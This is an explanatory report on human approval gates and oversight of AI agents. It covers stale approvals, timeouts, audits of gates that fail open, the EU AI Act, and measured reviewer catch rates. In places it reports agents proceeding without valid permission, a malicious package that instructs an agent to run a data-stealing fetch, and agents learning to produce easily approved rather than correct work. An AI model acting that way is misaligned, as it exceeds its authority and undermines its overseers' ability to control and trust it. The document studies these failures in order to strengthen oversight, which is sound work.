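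Some deployed products have enforced approvals incorrectly. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all describing flaws that the developers had since fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on, such as the contents of an approved script, had changed. The advisories do not establish how often such failures occur.

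An approval can also become outdated when the action stays the same. An employee might approve the $400 refund at noon, and the customer's bank might return the money at one o'clock. If the agent pays at two, the customer receives $400 twice. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each approval to the facts behind it, cancelling the approval if those facts change, and checking them again just before the action runs. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and compensated for one that had already taken effect. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and compared their system with one that never rechecks, so the replay doesn't show how much the method would help a real business.

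Other designs separate approval from permission to run. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval only changes the information available to the control system, which then applies all its rules to the action again. The system can therefore still block an approved refund if the shop has since frozen the account. *HGC* adds a single-use permission. The system uses it up immediately before sending the request, so a program that restarts after a crash cannot send the same payment again. However, if the crash happens after the permission is used up but before the request is sent, someone has to find out whether the payment went through.

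Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that agents can't be relied on to notice when an approval has lapsed. Five models worked on tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule. When permission changed and nobody notified them, all five mostly went ahead without valid permission, even when they could have looked up the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all such actions by three of the models but fewer by the other two.

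In a related coding test, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to publish to production before the agents had finished. A service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 unauthorised changes, while one that also checked the permission at the moment of publication accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases where the second service refused, the agents published to a separate test environment instead, as their instructions allowed, so a binding refusal did not have to waste the work.

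Standing approvals let later matching requests through without a new decision, as Claude Code's allow rules do. AWS advises limiting each approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it revocable. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.

### When nobody answers or something breaks

When part of a gate breaks or a request times out, the gate fails closed if the action stays blocked and fails open if the action goes ahead. The AARM specification recommends denying an approval request that nobody answers in time. If the system has put an action on hold, for example because it lacks information, the specification forbids letting that action through on a timeout. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer before falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the operation.

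However, blocking an action is not always safe. If an agent asks to freeze a stolen payment card and nobody answers, the thief can keep spending. The organisation should decide in advance what happens in such cases, and might allow a temporary freeze that a person can lift later. It should not apply the same timeout rule to freezing a card and sending money.

A broken component is harder to notice than a timeout, because a gate that has failed open doesn't interrupt anyone, and people may take the absence of problems as a sign that it works. Jarmak found two such failures in her own systems.

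### Jarmak's audit of her own gates

Jarmak had built an approval queue to reserve certain decisions for people. When she audited it, she found that missing components let scripts continue without waiting for a person to decide. The system also did not properly validate the commands it constructed, so the command that ran might not match the proposal a person had reviewed.

The other failure was in an automated check that required an agent to reproduce a fault before changing any code. The check stopped enforcing this rule when a program it needed was missing. The project documented the failure instead of counting the installed check as protection. These two cases come from one engineer's systems and don't provide a failure rate, but they show that a gate included in a system's design can fail to operate.

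Jarmak distinguishes mechanical gates from attentional ones. A mechanical gate blocks an action until a technical condition holds, such as a valid signature. In her own setup, commands that change anything only show what they would do unless the user adds the `--apply` option. An attentional gate shows a person evidence and requires a decision. These gates can fail if the technical condition is wrong or if the person clicks without reading the evidence. Most human oversight gates need both parts, because a person's decision can't stop an action without a mechanism to enforce it, and the mechanism can't detect whether the person thought about the decision.

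One of Jarmak's mechanical gates required a code change to score at least 850 out of 1,000 in repeated reviews by a model. One change passed on its sixth attempt, with a score of 950. The threshold was meant to save human attention, but Jarmak did not record how much time the maintainers saved or how many faults escaped. The gate enforced the threshold, but nobody knows how well the scores tracked the faults people cared about.

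Jarmak recommends testing a gate in a contained environment, since a failed test on a live system could cause the harm the gate should prevent. The team names the action, the gate and the person who decides, and settles beforehand what result would show that the gate works. It then disables each component the gate depends on, one at a time, and tries approvals, rejections, changes, cancellations and timeouts. A rejected action must not run by any route. If someone changes an action and the change alters its effect, the gate must require approval again.

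For the shop, this would mean testing on a copy of the refund system with no real money in it. The team would reject a refund once with everything working and once with the approval application switched off. Each time, they would check the payment records, since the message on the screen may be wrong. Jarmak advises repairing or removing any gate that fails. A gate that does not work can be worse than none if managers have given the agent more freedom because of it.

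### Can people do the job at all?

A gate can pass all these tests and still depend on a person who decides badly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this is normal. Green examined 41 such policies from several countries. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

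Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. A government body can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Giving officials real discretion is not enough either, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release defendants, which increased detention. The policies that demand "meaningful" oversight do not define it precisely, and Green finds its usual components either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

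Green argues that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame a junior official when the algorithm causes harm. Green would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight in writing, with evidence that people can perform the oversight, and to get public approval before using either.

Green also cites some positive evidence, an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Jarmak replies that code review gives people unusually good access to evidence. A reviewer can read the exact change, run tests, look at the project's history and delay the merge until satisfied. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant has nothing comparable, because no test can show what the defendant will do after release.

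This is a good reason not to apply Green's conclusion directly to software. But access to evidence does not ensure that reviewers use it or agree on what it means. The maintainers in METR's study could inspect the code fully and still turned down some human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Not every agent action is as easy to inspect as a code change, either. A reviewer may be able to check a refund against the delivery record but has to guess how the recipient of a sensitive email will react. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies to each kind of gate, and that evidence has to include how often the gate's reviewers catch faults.

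### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deploying organisation to implement.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. Sterz and colleagues find that these requirements reflect causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but include little that corresponds to fitting intentions.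 They also point out that the requirements cover understanding the system's output but don't mention its input.

Article 14 does not generally require a human oversight gate. A system that acts immediately could comply if people can monitor it, reverse its decisions and stop it. If an action is irreversible, people can override it only beforehand, so a gate may be the only practical way to comply. The article explicitly requires something like a gate only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. In that case, the organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

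These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that gives an older high-risk agent a new model or new tools may therefore bring it under Article 14 if the change counts as significant.

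## How often reviewers catch faults

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty candidates that they reject or correct. It can rarely be measured in ordinary work, because a fault that a reviewer misses may never be discovered. Researchers therefore plant faults and count how many the reviewers find.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported such a test when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a study environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

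The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

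If a refusal from either the person or the classifier were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 percent), only six more than the classifier alone. The other 110 would have been escaped faults, which pass both the automated checks and any human review.

The testers caught few commands overall, but they did even worse on the 116 that the classifier missed. They caught six of these, compared with about 16 at their overall rate. The difference is probably too large to be chance, so these commands were apparently harder for people to catch too. Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, describes a command that could defeat auto mode. A malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch model files before running a project's tests, and the program that fetches them also steals data. A reviewer would probably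 take that command for routine setup.

The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If the classifier had sent every command it blocked to the testers, and they had decided as they did in the study, they would have approved 800 of the 937. Together, the classifier and testers would have stopped only 13.0 percent of the dangerous commands. This estimate is pessimistic, because people might look harder at a command that comes with a warning, but it is still a good reason not to let a quick approval override a hard denial.

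Testers caught about 17 percent of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also be the ones who click quickly. Even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six planted commands, so fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses.

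The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully and would know which files mattered. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to recognise. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the test, and its article does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study. The gap between 13.6 and 89.0 percent is large enough that the classifier very likely did better than these testers on these commands, but how it compares with an attentive expert is much less certain.

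Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its March engineering article, it calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. This advice makes sense if an expert reviewing a few important changes catches far more than a tester clicking through dozens of prompts. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

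### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, and suspects that many do so by reflex. But a careful reviewer would also approve most commands if few were harmful. If 10 of every 1,000 commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent, and one who rejected 3 percent would turn down at least 20 harmless commands. Working out what share of harmful commands reviewers catch therefore requires knowing how many commands were harmful as well as how many were approved.

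Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a far higher share than for commands. One likely reason is that plans give users more to disagree with. A safe plan may still take an approach the user dislikes, whereas few people have strong feelings about a command that lists files. Plans also come before the work, when changing direction is easy, and users see far fewer plans than commands.

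Plans are probably also easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A user who reads the plan "I will replace the login system" has a better idea of what they are agreeing to.

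Some developers may also do their main checking before any approval prompt appears. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Someone who has just corrected a plan may reasonably approve the commands that carry it out, but the agent could depart from the plan without the user noticing.

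Nobody has counted how many of the plans were faulty, so the 39 percent figure is not a catch rate either. The gap suggests that people think more about plans than about commands, but it doesn't show that they catch a larger share of the faults.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from account holders who had agreed to its use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

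These percentages describe flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. Anthropic does not publish how often the systems flagged each kind of session.

Users also chose their own mode. People working on important systems, where a mistake would do more damage in either mode, may have preferred manual approval, as Anthropic advises. Other users in manual mode may have set broad allow rules that let harmful commands run without a prompt. The model that graded the sessions could also have missed some of the same harms as the classifier. The comparison gives some evidence that auto mode is no worse in practice, but it cannot establish that auto mode halves the harm.

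For many Claude Code users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review, so even an imperfect classifier is an improvement. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62 percent of users have at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

### Studies in which people caught more

Reviewers did better in several independent experiments, but in none did they find nearly all the faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the first solution to each task, and two of the six solutions contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent.

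Most participants who missed a fault had tried to check the work. They relied on the supplied tests alone in only six of the 71 cases. In 23 others they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code. One program was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a cancelled charge did not reveal the fault, but a charge and an equal refund would have. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise it.

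Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their reviews were good. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their success rate rose from 28 to 51 percent after they saw their results from the first three tasks. They did not check more often in the second half, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may account for some of the improvement. The success rate also varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks, so the overall rate of 39 percent is not a general figure for programmers.

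People without technical training can also catch many faults if the requests are easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven. Nearly all of them allowed one of the seven, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. They blocked 68 percent of the other six.

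A second group saw only ten of the actions, selected by a model, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9 percent, so fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful. A third group first wrote rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that came back to them. Overall, the group blocked only about 40 percent. Yan's experiment doesn't explain why they approved so many, but choosing "ask" clearly postponed the decision without making it safer. All three groups felt similarly in control.

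The approval screen that Hossain and colleagues built reduced unsafe approvals partly by making requests easier to understand. Reviewers answered 57 percent of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 82 percent with the new screen. But when a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the new screen, the same number as with a plain log.

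Better presentation does not always help reviewers catch more faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent that browses the web. In one test, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a pizza order, although the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study with 12 people, participants found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed reasonable.

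Supervision worked well in an experiment on "dark patterns", designs that push website visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared 22 people working alone with the same people watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent, which they could interrupt. With the agent, they avoided ten of the 16 designs more often and two less often. For example, 80 percent avoided sharing data through a pre-ticked box, compared with 33 percent when working alone. Some of the improvement was due to Operator, which was the most careful of six agents and paused for confirmation at several of the designs. Participants also paid so much attention to the agent's route that they noticed fewer of the designs.

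| Study | Reviewers | How common the faults were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | One planted prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
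| Hossain and colleagues, new screen | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 75.8% |

Anthropic's testers encountered faults least often and also caught the smallest share. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the rarity of faults caused the low catch rate, but research on visual search makes it likely. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. People who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they report a target. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so expertise doesn't remove it. If the same applies to approval prompts, a more reliable agent will make fewer mistakes, but its reviewers will miss a larger share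 of them.

### Complacency and loss of skill

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a system less closely once it has proved reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that it can return quickly after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

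*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code changes in real projects. As reviewers gained experience with agents' work, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have become complacent, or they may have learned which agents to trust and how to give them better instructions. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of the faults the reviewers missed.

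Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so users rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice at it and become worse at recognising mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

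Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes by agent developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers could require reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that people can judge them together. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. They could also watch for warning signs, such as a reviewer who spends less time on each request while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might misuse the data to judge employees' performance.

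Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also reject the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that reading an explanation takes the same attention that long use erodes, and that an explanation can itself be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support the second argument, but Hossain and colleagues' results show that some displays do help.

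The evidence for complacency is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on skill concerns other kinds of automation or chatbots, and their paper does not test the proposed remedies. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects than people who rarely did. The study compared 36 people at one moment, so it can't rule out a gradual decline, but it found no sign of one. Python skill did matter, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17 percent. A real loss of skill would therefore leave more defects unfixed.

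### Planting faults to measure attention

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch faults by planting known ones among an agent's requests. Mitchell and colleagues' paper includes this among its remedies for missed faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends it for agents that need human approval, with the system blocking each planted action before it can have any effect. If reviewers approve everything automatically, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

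The shop with the refund agent could plant a request to refund a "lost" parcel whose delivery record shows the customer's signature. If an employee approves it, the system stops the payment and tells the employee it was a test. Airports already test screeners in a similar way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, which gives screeners regular feedback and lets managers measure their performance.

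Planted faults can improve attention as well as measure it, but they need to resemble the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in only 10 percent of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials that all contained a T helped people find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any false alarms. When people had to look for either of two letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the test trials. If a shop planted only wrongful refunds for parcels that had been delivered, this might do little to help its staff notice refunds for the wrong amount.

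The benefit apparently came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback. Staff who regularly see planted refunds may therefore catch more real faults, in which case their score would not apply to a gate without such tests. Planting faults is also not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each scan.

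Measuring reviewers' speed is a weaker check than testing them with deliberate faults. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students a tool that sometimes suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that decreased a counter that should increase. Students who spent longer on each suggestion accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones, but the relationship was weak. Those who more often accepted suggestions with a single key press accepted many more wrong ones. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who accepts every suggestion accepts every wrong one, but a very high acceptance rate is still a reason to test a reviewer with deliberate faults.

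Planting only a few faults gives a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the shop plants 20 bad refunds and its staff catch 12, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 69 percent. A small shop might need months to plant 100 bad refunds without making false requests a large part of its employees' work.

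## What a rejection says about the agent

When a reviewer rejects a planted fault, the team knows the rejection was right, but an ordinary rejection is harder to interpret. The agent may have made a mistake, the reviewer may have wanted something else, or somebody may have closed the request without reading it. A team that counts every rejection as an agent error will misjudge the agent and may spend time fixing faults the agent does not have.

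### Why projects reject agents' code

Most of the evidence comes from pull requests on GitHub, where anyone can read the discussion. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests from five coding agents by the main reason for rejection.

| Main reason | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the request in any meaningful way | 228 | 38% |
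| The request was unsuitable, for example a duplicate or an unwanted feature | 188 | 31% |
| The code was wrong or incomplete, or failed the project's tests | 133 | 22% |
| The agent did not follow instructions, or there was a licensing problem | 13 | 2% |
| The request was no longer accessible | 38 | 6% |

Of the 188 unsuitable requests, 142 duplicated work in another request. The code in a duplicate may be good, and a person may have mistakenly assigned the same job twice. The unreviewed requests are even weaker evidence about the agent, since only bots, if anyone, had acted on them. If the unreviewed and inaccessible requests are excluded, faults in the code account for 40 percent of rejections instead of 22 percent, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a rejection.

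Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 agentic pull requests, excluding any that only bots had reviewed. Projects had rejected 353 of them. In 126 of these rejections (35.7 percent) the agent had clearly failed, because a test failed or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2 percent) had causes in the project's workflow, such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 117 (33.1 percent) showed no reason. The agent was therefore at fault in between 36 and 69 percent of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were due to its failures.

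This uncertainty can change a comparison between agents. In the larger set from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, projects rejected 46 percent of requests from Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, and 29 percent of those from Codex. But only 24 percent of Devin's sampled rejections were clear agent failures, compared with 48 percent of Codex's. Multiplying the rates gives clear failures in about 11 percent of Devin's requests and 14 percent of Codex's. If every unexplained rejection was also the agent's fault, the figures would be about 25 and 24 percent. Either way, the gap shrinks from 17 points to about 3 or less.

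*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejected fixes, although bug fixes should be easier to judge than new features because a fix either restores the correct behaviour or does not. Projects closed 53 for inactivity and only 17 because the fix was incorrect. In another 26 cases the agent had crashed, become unreachable or reached a usage limit, which are failures of the service and not evidence of how well the agent writes code.

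These studies all draw on AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, so their data overlap and they do not confirm one another independently. They also describe agents from 2025. Newer agents probably make fewer coding mistakes, but their pull requests can still be rejected because two people assigned the same job.

### Rejections without an explanation

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 attempts by agents to make software run faster. Of these, 480 were rejected, 61 percent of them without a stated reason. Thirty-seven percent of the rejections came within a day and without any human text. Some rejections involved no human decision, because the agent Devin closes its own requests after a week without activity. It did so 37 times, and in 26 of those cases no person had written anything.

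Many unexplained rejections may be correct, which is a reason not to discard them as noise. Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected changes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. Only six met their standard, which for most claims meant at least half of the promised speed-up. Four achieved less, and 13 did not deliver the improvement. Six of those 13 made the program slower, in one case 80 times slower on a small database query. The tests were short, and Qi and colleagues did not select the 23 rejections for being unexplained. Still, the results suggest that a maintainer who rejects such a change without comment is often right to reject it.

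Approvals can mislead too, because a count of merged requests treats a change as a success even if it doesn't work. Qi and colleagues reran 30 changes that projects had merged. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed gain, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In one project, the owner merged a Codex change four minutes after opening the request. The change was supposed to save the results of a calculation for reuse, but the code never saved them, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

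The outcome also depends on who receives the request. Projects that had merged few earlier agent requests accepted 33 percent of the performance changes, while projects that had merged nearly all of them accepted 84 percent. Codex users normally open the request from a personal account and then merge it themselves, whereas Copilot and Devin open requests from bot accounts and somebody else has to decide. Codex's higher acceptance rate therefore partly reflects people approving their own agent's work. Reviewers also change over time, and those in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more as they gained experience.

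### Who rejected AgentX's ideas?

Outside open-source software, the most detailed breakdown comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that propose, program and test changes to the app's recommendations. In three weeks the agents produced 374 ideas, 268 of which failed validation before any programming began.

In 64.7 percent of the rejections, the setting that the idea would change was already in use by another experiment or otherwise unavailable. In another 14.5 percent, the idea needed data about users or videos that the live system did not supply. Lao and colleagues attribute about 91 percent of the rejections to such limits of the platform and about 9 percent to the agent, which had broken a fixed constraint or proposed something weak or risky.

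Most of these rejections probably came from a machine. The published validation instructions describe an autonomous agent that must not read or wait for human reviews. A person then sees the ideas that pass and can approve, revise, defer or reject them. But Lao and colleagues say elsewhere that validation includes human review, and they do not count human and automated rejections separately, so the breakdown is poor evidence of what human reviewers object to.

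The breakdown of reasons also favors the agent. Each idea received only one reason, and a settings conflict took precedence over all others, so an idea that was both blocked and weak counted only as blocked. The agent had instructions to look for such conflicts before proposing anything, so some of them were arguably its own mistakes. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of ideas out of 268, but they match exactly for 173, so they may cover only some of the rejections.

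Even if the true share of agent errors is two or three times higher, a better model would save only a minority of the lost ideas. Lao and colleagues propose checking which settings are free before the agent starts thinking of ideas, which would take less effort than improving the model.

### Three rates from the same ten cases

Jarmak defines three rates for measuring how reviewers respond to an agent. The approval rate is the share of proposals that reviewers approve, the unmodified approval rate is the share they approve without changes, and the modification rate is the share they change. Each rate should be calculated for a single type of action and include every proposal of that type sent for review.

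| What happened | Refunds |
|---|---|
| An employee approved the refund as proposed | 4 |
| An employee corrected the amount, then approved | 3 |
| An employee rejected the refund | 1 |
| Nobody answered before the time limit | 2 |

The approval rate is 70 percent, the unmodified approval rate 40 percent and the modification rate 30 percent. If the shop leaves out the two timeouts, the approval rate rises to seven out of eight, or 88 percent. If it records only the refunds it paid, the rate is 100 percent. A manager who reads either figure might let the agent pay refunds without review, although employees had to correct three of the seven they approved.

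A timeout may result from a staff shortage rather than a bad proposal, so counting it as a failure can be unfair to the agent. The shop should keep timeouts in the total but also report them separately.

Corrections differ in importance too. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time period or the database it will run on. The approval rate is 100 percent, yet the agent would repeat a serious error if it worked alone. Fixing punctuation in a message also counts as a modification. A team therefore needs to record what the reviewer changed and decide which changes are serious before calculating the rates.

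The same problem affects published merge rates. Among the 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 56 (15.4 percent) needed visible help from a reviewer. In half of these the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer made changes directly. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests but only one of Codex's 167. This doesn't prove that Codex needed less correction, because its users may have corrected the code before opening the request, or merged it without checking.

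None of the three rates measures whether the reviewers were right. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends also recording how long approvals take and having someone check the quality of a sample of reviews.

### What to record

Reasons are hard to reconstruct afterwards. When two of the researchers in the study by Abujadallah and colleagues separately read the discussions of the 306 rejected fixes, they disagreed about 93 of them. Reviewers should therefore give a reason when they make the decision. For a rejected refund, a useful record might look like this:

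| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Refund the full $400 for an order with a lost parcel |
| Version | The model, prompt, tools and rules in use that day |
| Reason | The order had two parcels, and only one was lost |
| Correction | Refund $150, the price of the items in the lost parcel |
| Reviewer | The employee who decided, and the time taken |
| Later outcome | The customer confirmed that the other parcel had arrived |

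The version matters because changing the prompt may remove a fault or introduce one. With the reviewer's name, the shop can notice if one employee rejects far more refunds than the others. The later outcome may show that the rejection was wrong, for example if the second parcel turns out to be lost as well. The shop needs the same record for approvals and timeouts so that it can compare them with the rejections.

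The reason for a rejection should begin with what the reviewer saw, because the cause may be less certain. The agent may have overlooked the second parcel, or the delivery system may have shown it only one. A new prompt might help in the first case but not in the second. Jarmak advises looking for the earliest mistake that led to the failure. If the logs don't show the cause, the team should mark it as unresolved and note what information was missing.

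Software cannot yet make this judgement reliably. Jarmak cites a 2025 test on failures in multi-agent systems, in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. Newer methods do better, but Jarmak still recommends that a named person confirm any cause that will lead to a repair or affect how the team judges the agent.

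### From one rejection to a new test

The employee's rejection stops the $400 payment, and the shop can then refund $150. The software should not let the agent keep resubmitting the $400 request, because a less careful employee might approve it. Any new request for the same order should show the earlier rejection and its reason.

The shop can also turn the case into a regression test, which checks that later versions do not repeat an old mistake. The test gives the agent an order with two parcels, one of them lost, and passes only if the agent refunds just the lost items. It should vary the prices and the number of parcels, since an agent could otherwise pass by handling only this one order correctly. The shop could also add an automated check that compares every proposed refund with the price of the lost items. It should first run this check on past refunds that were correct, because the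 check might block many good proposals if, for example, the shop also refunds delivery charges.

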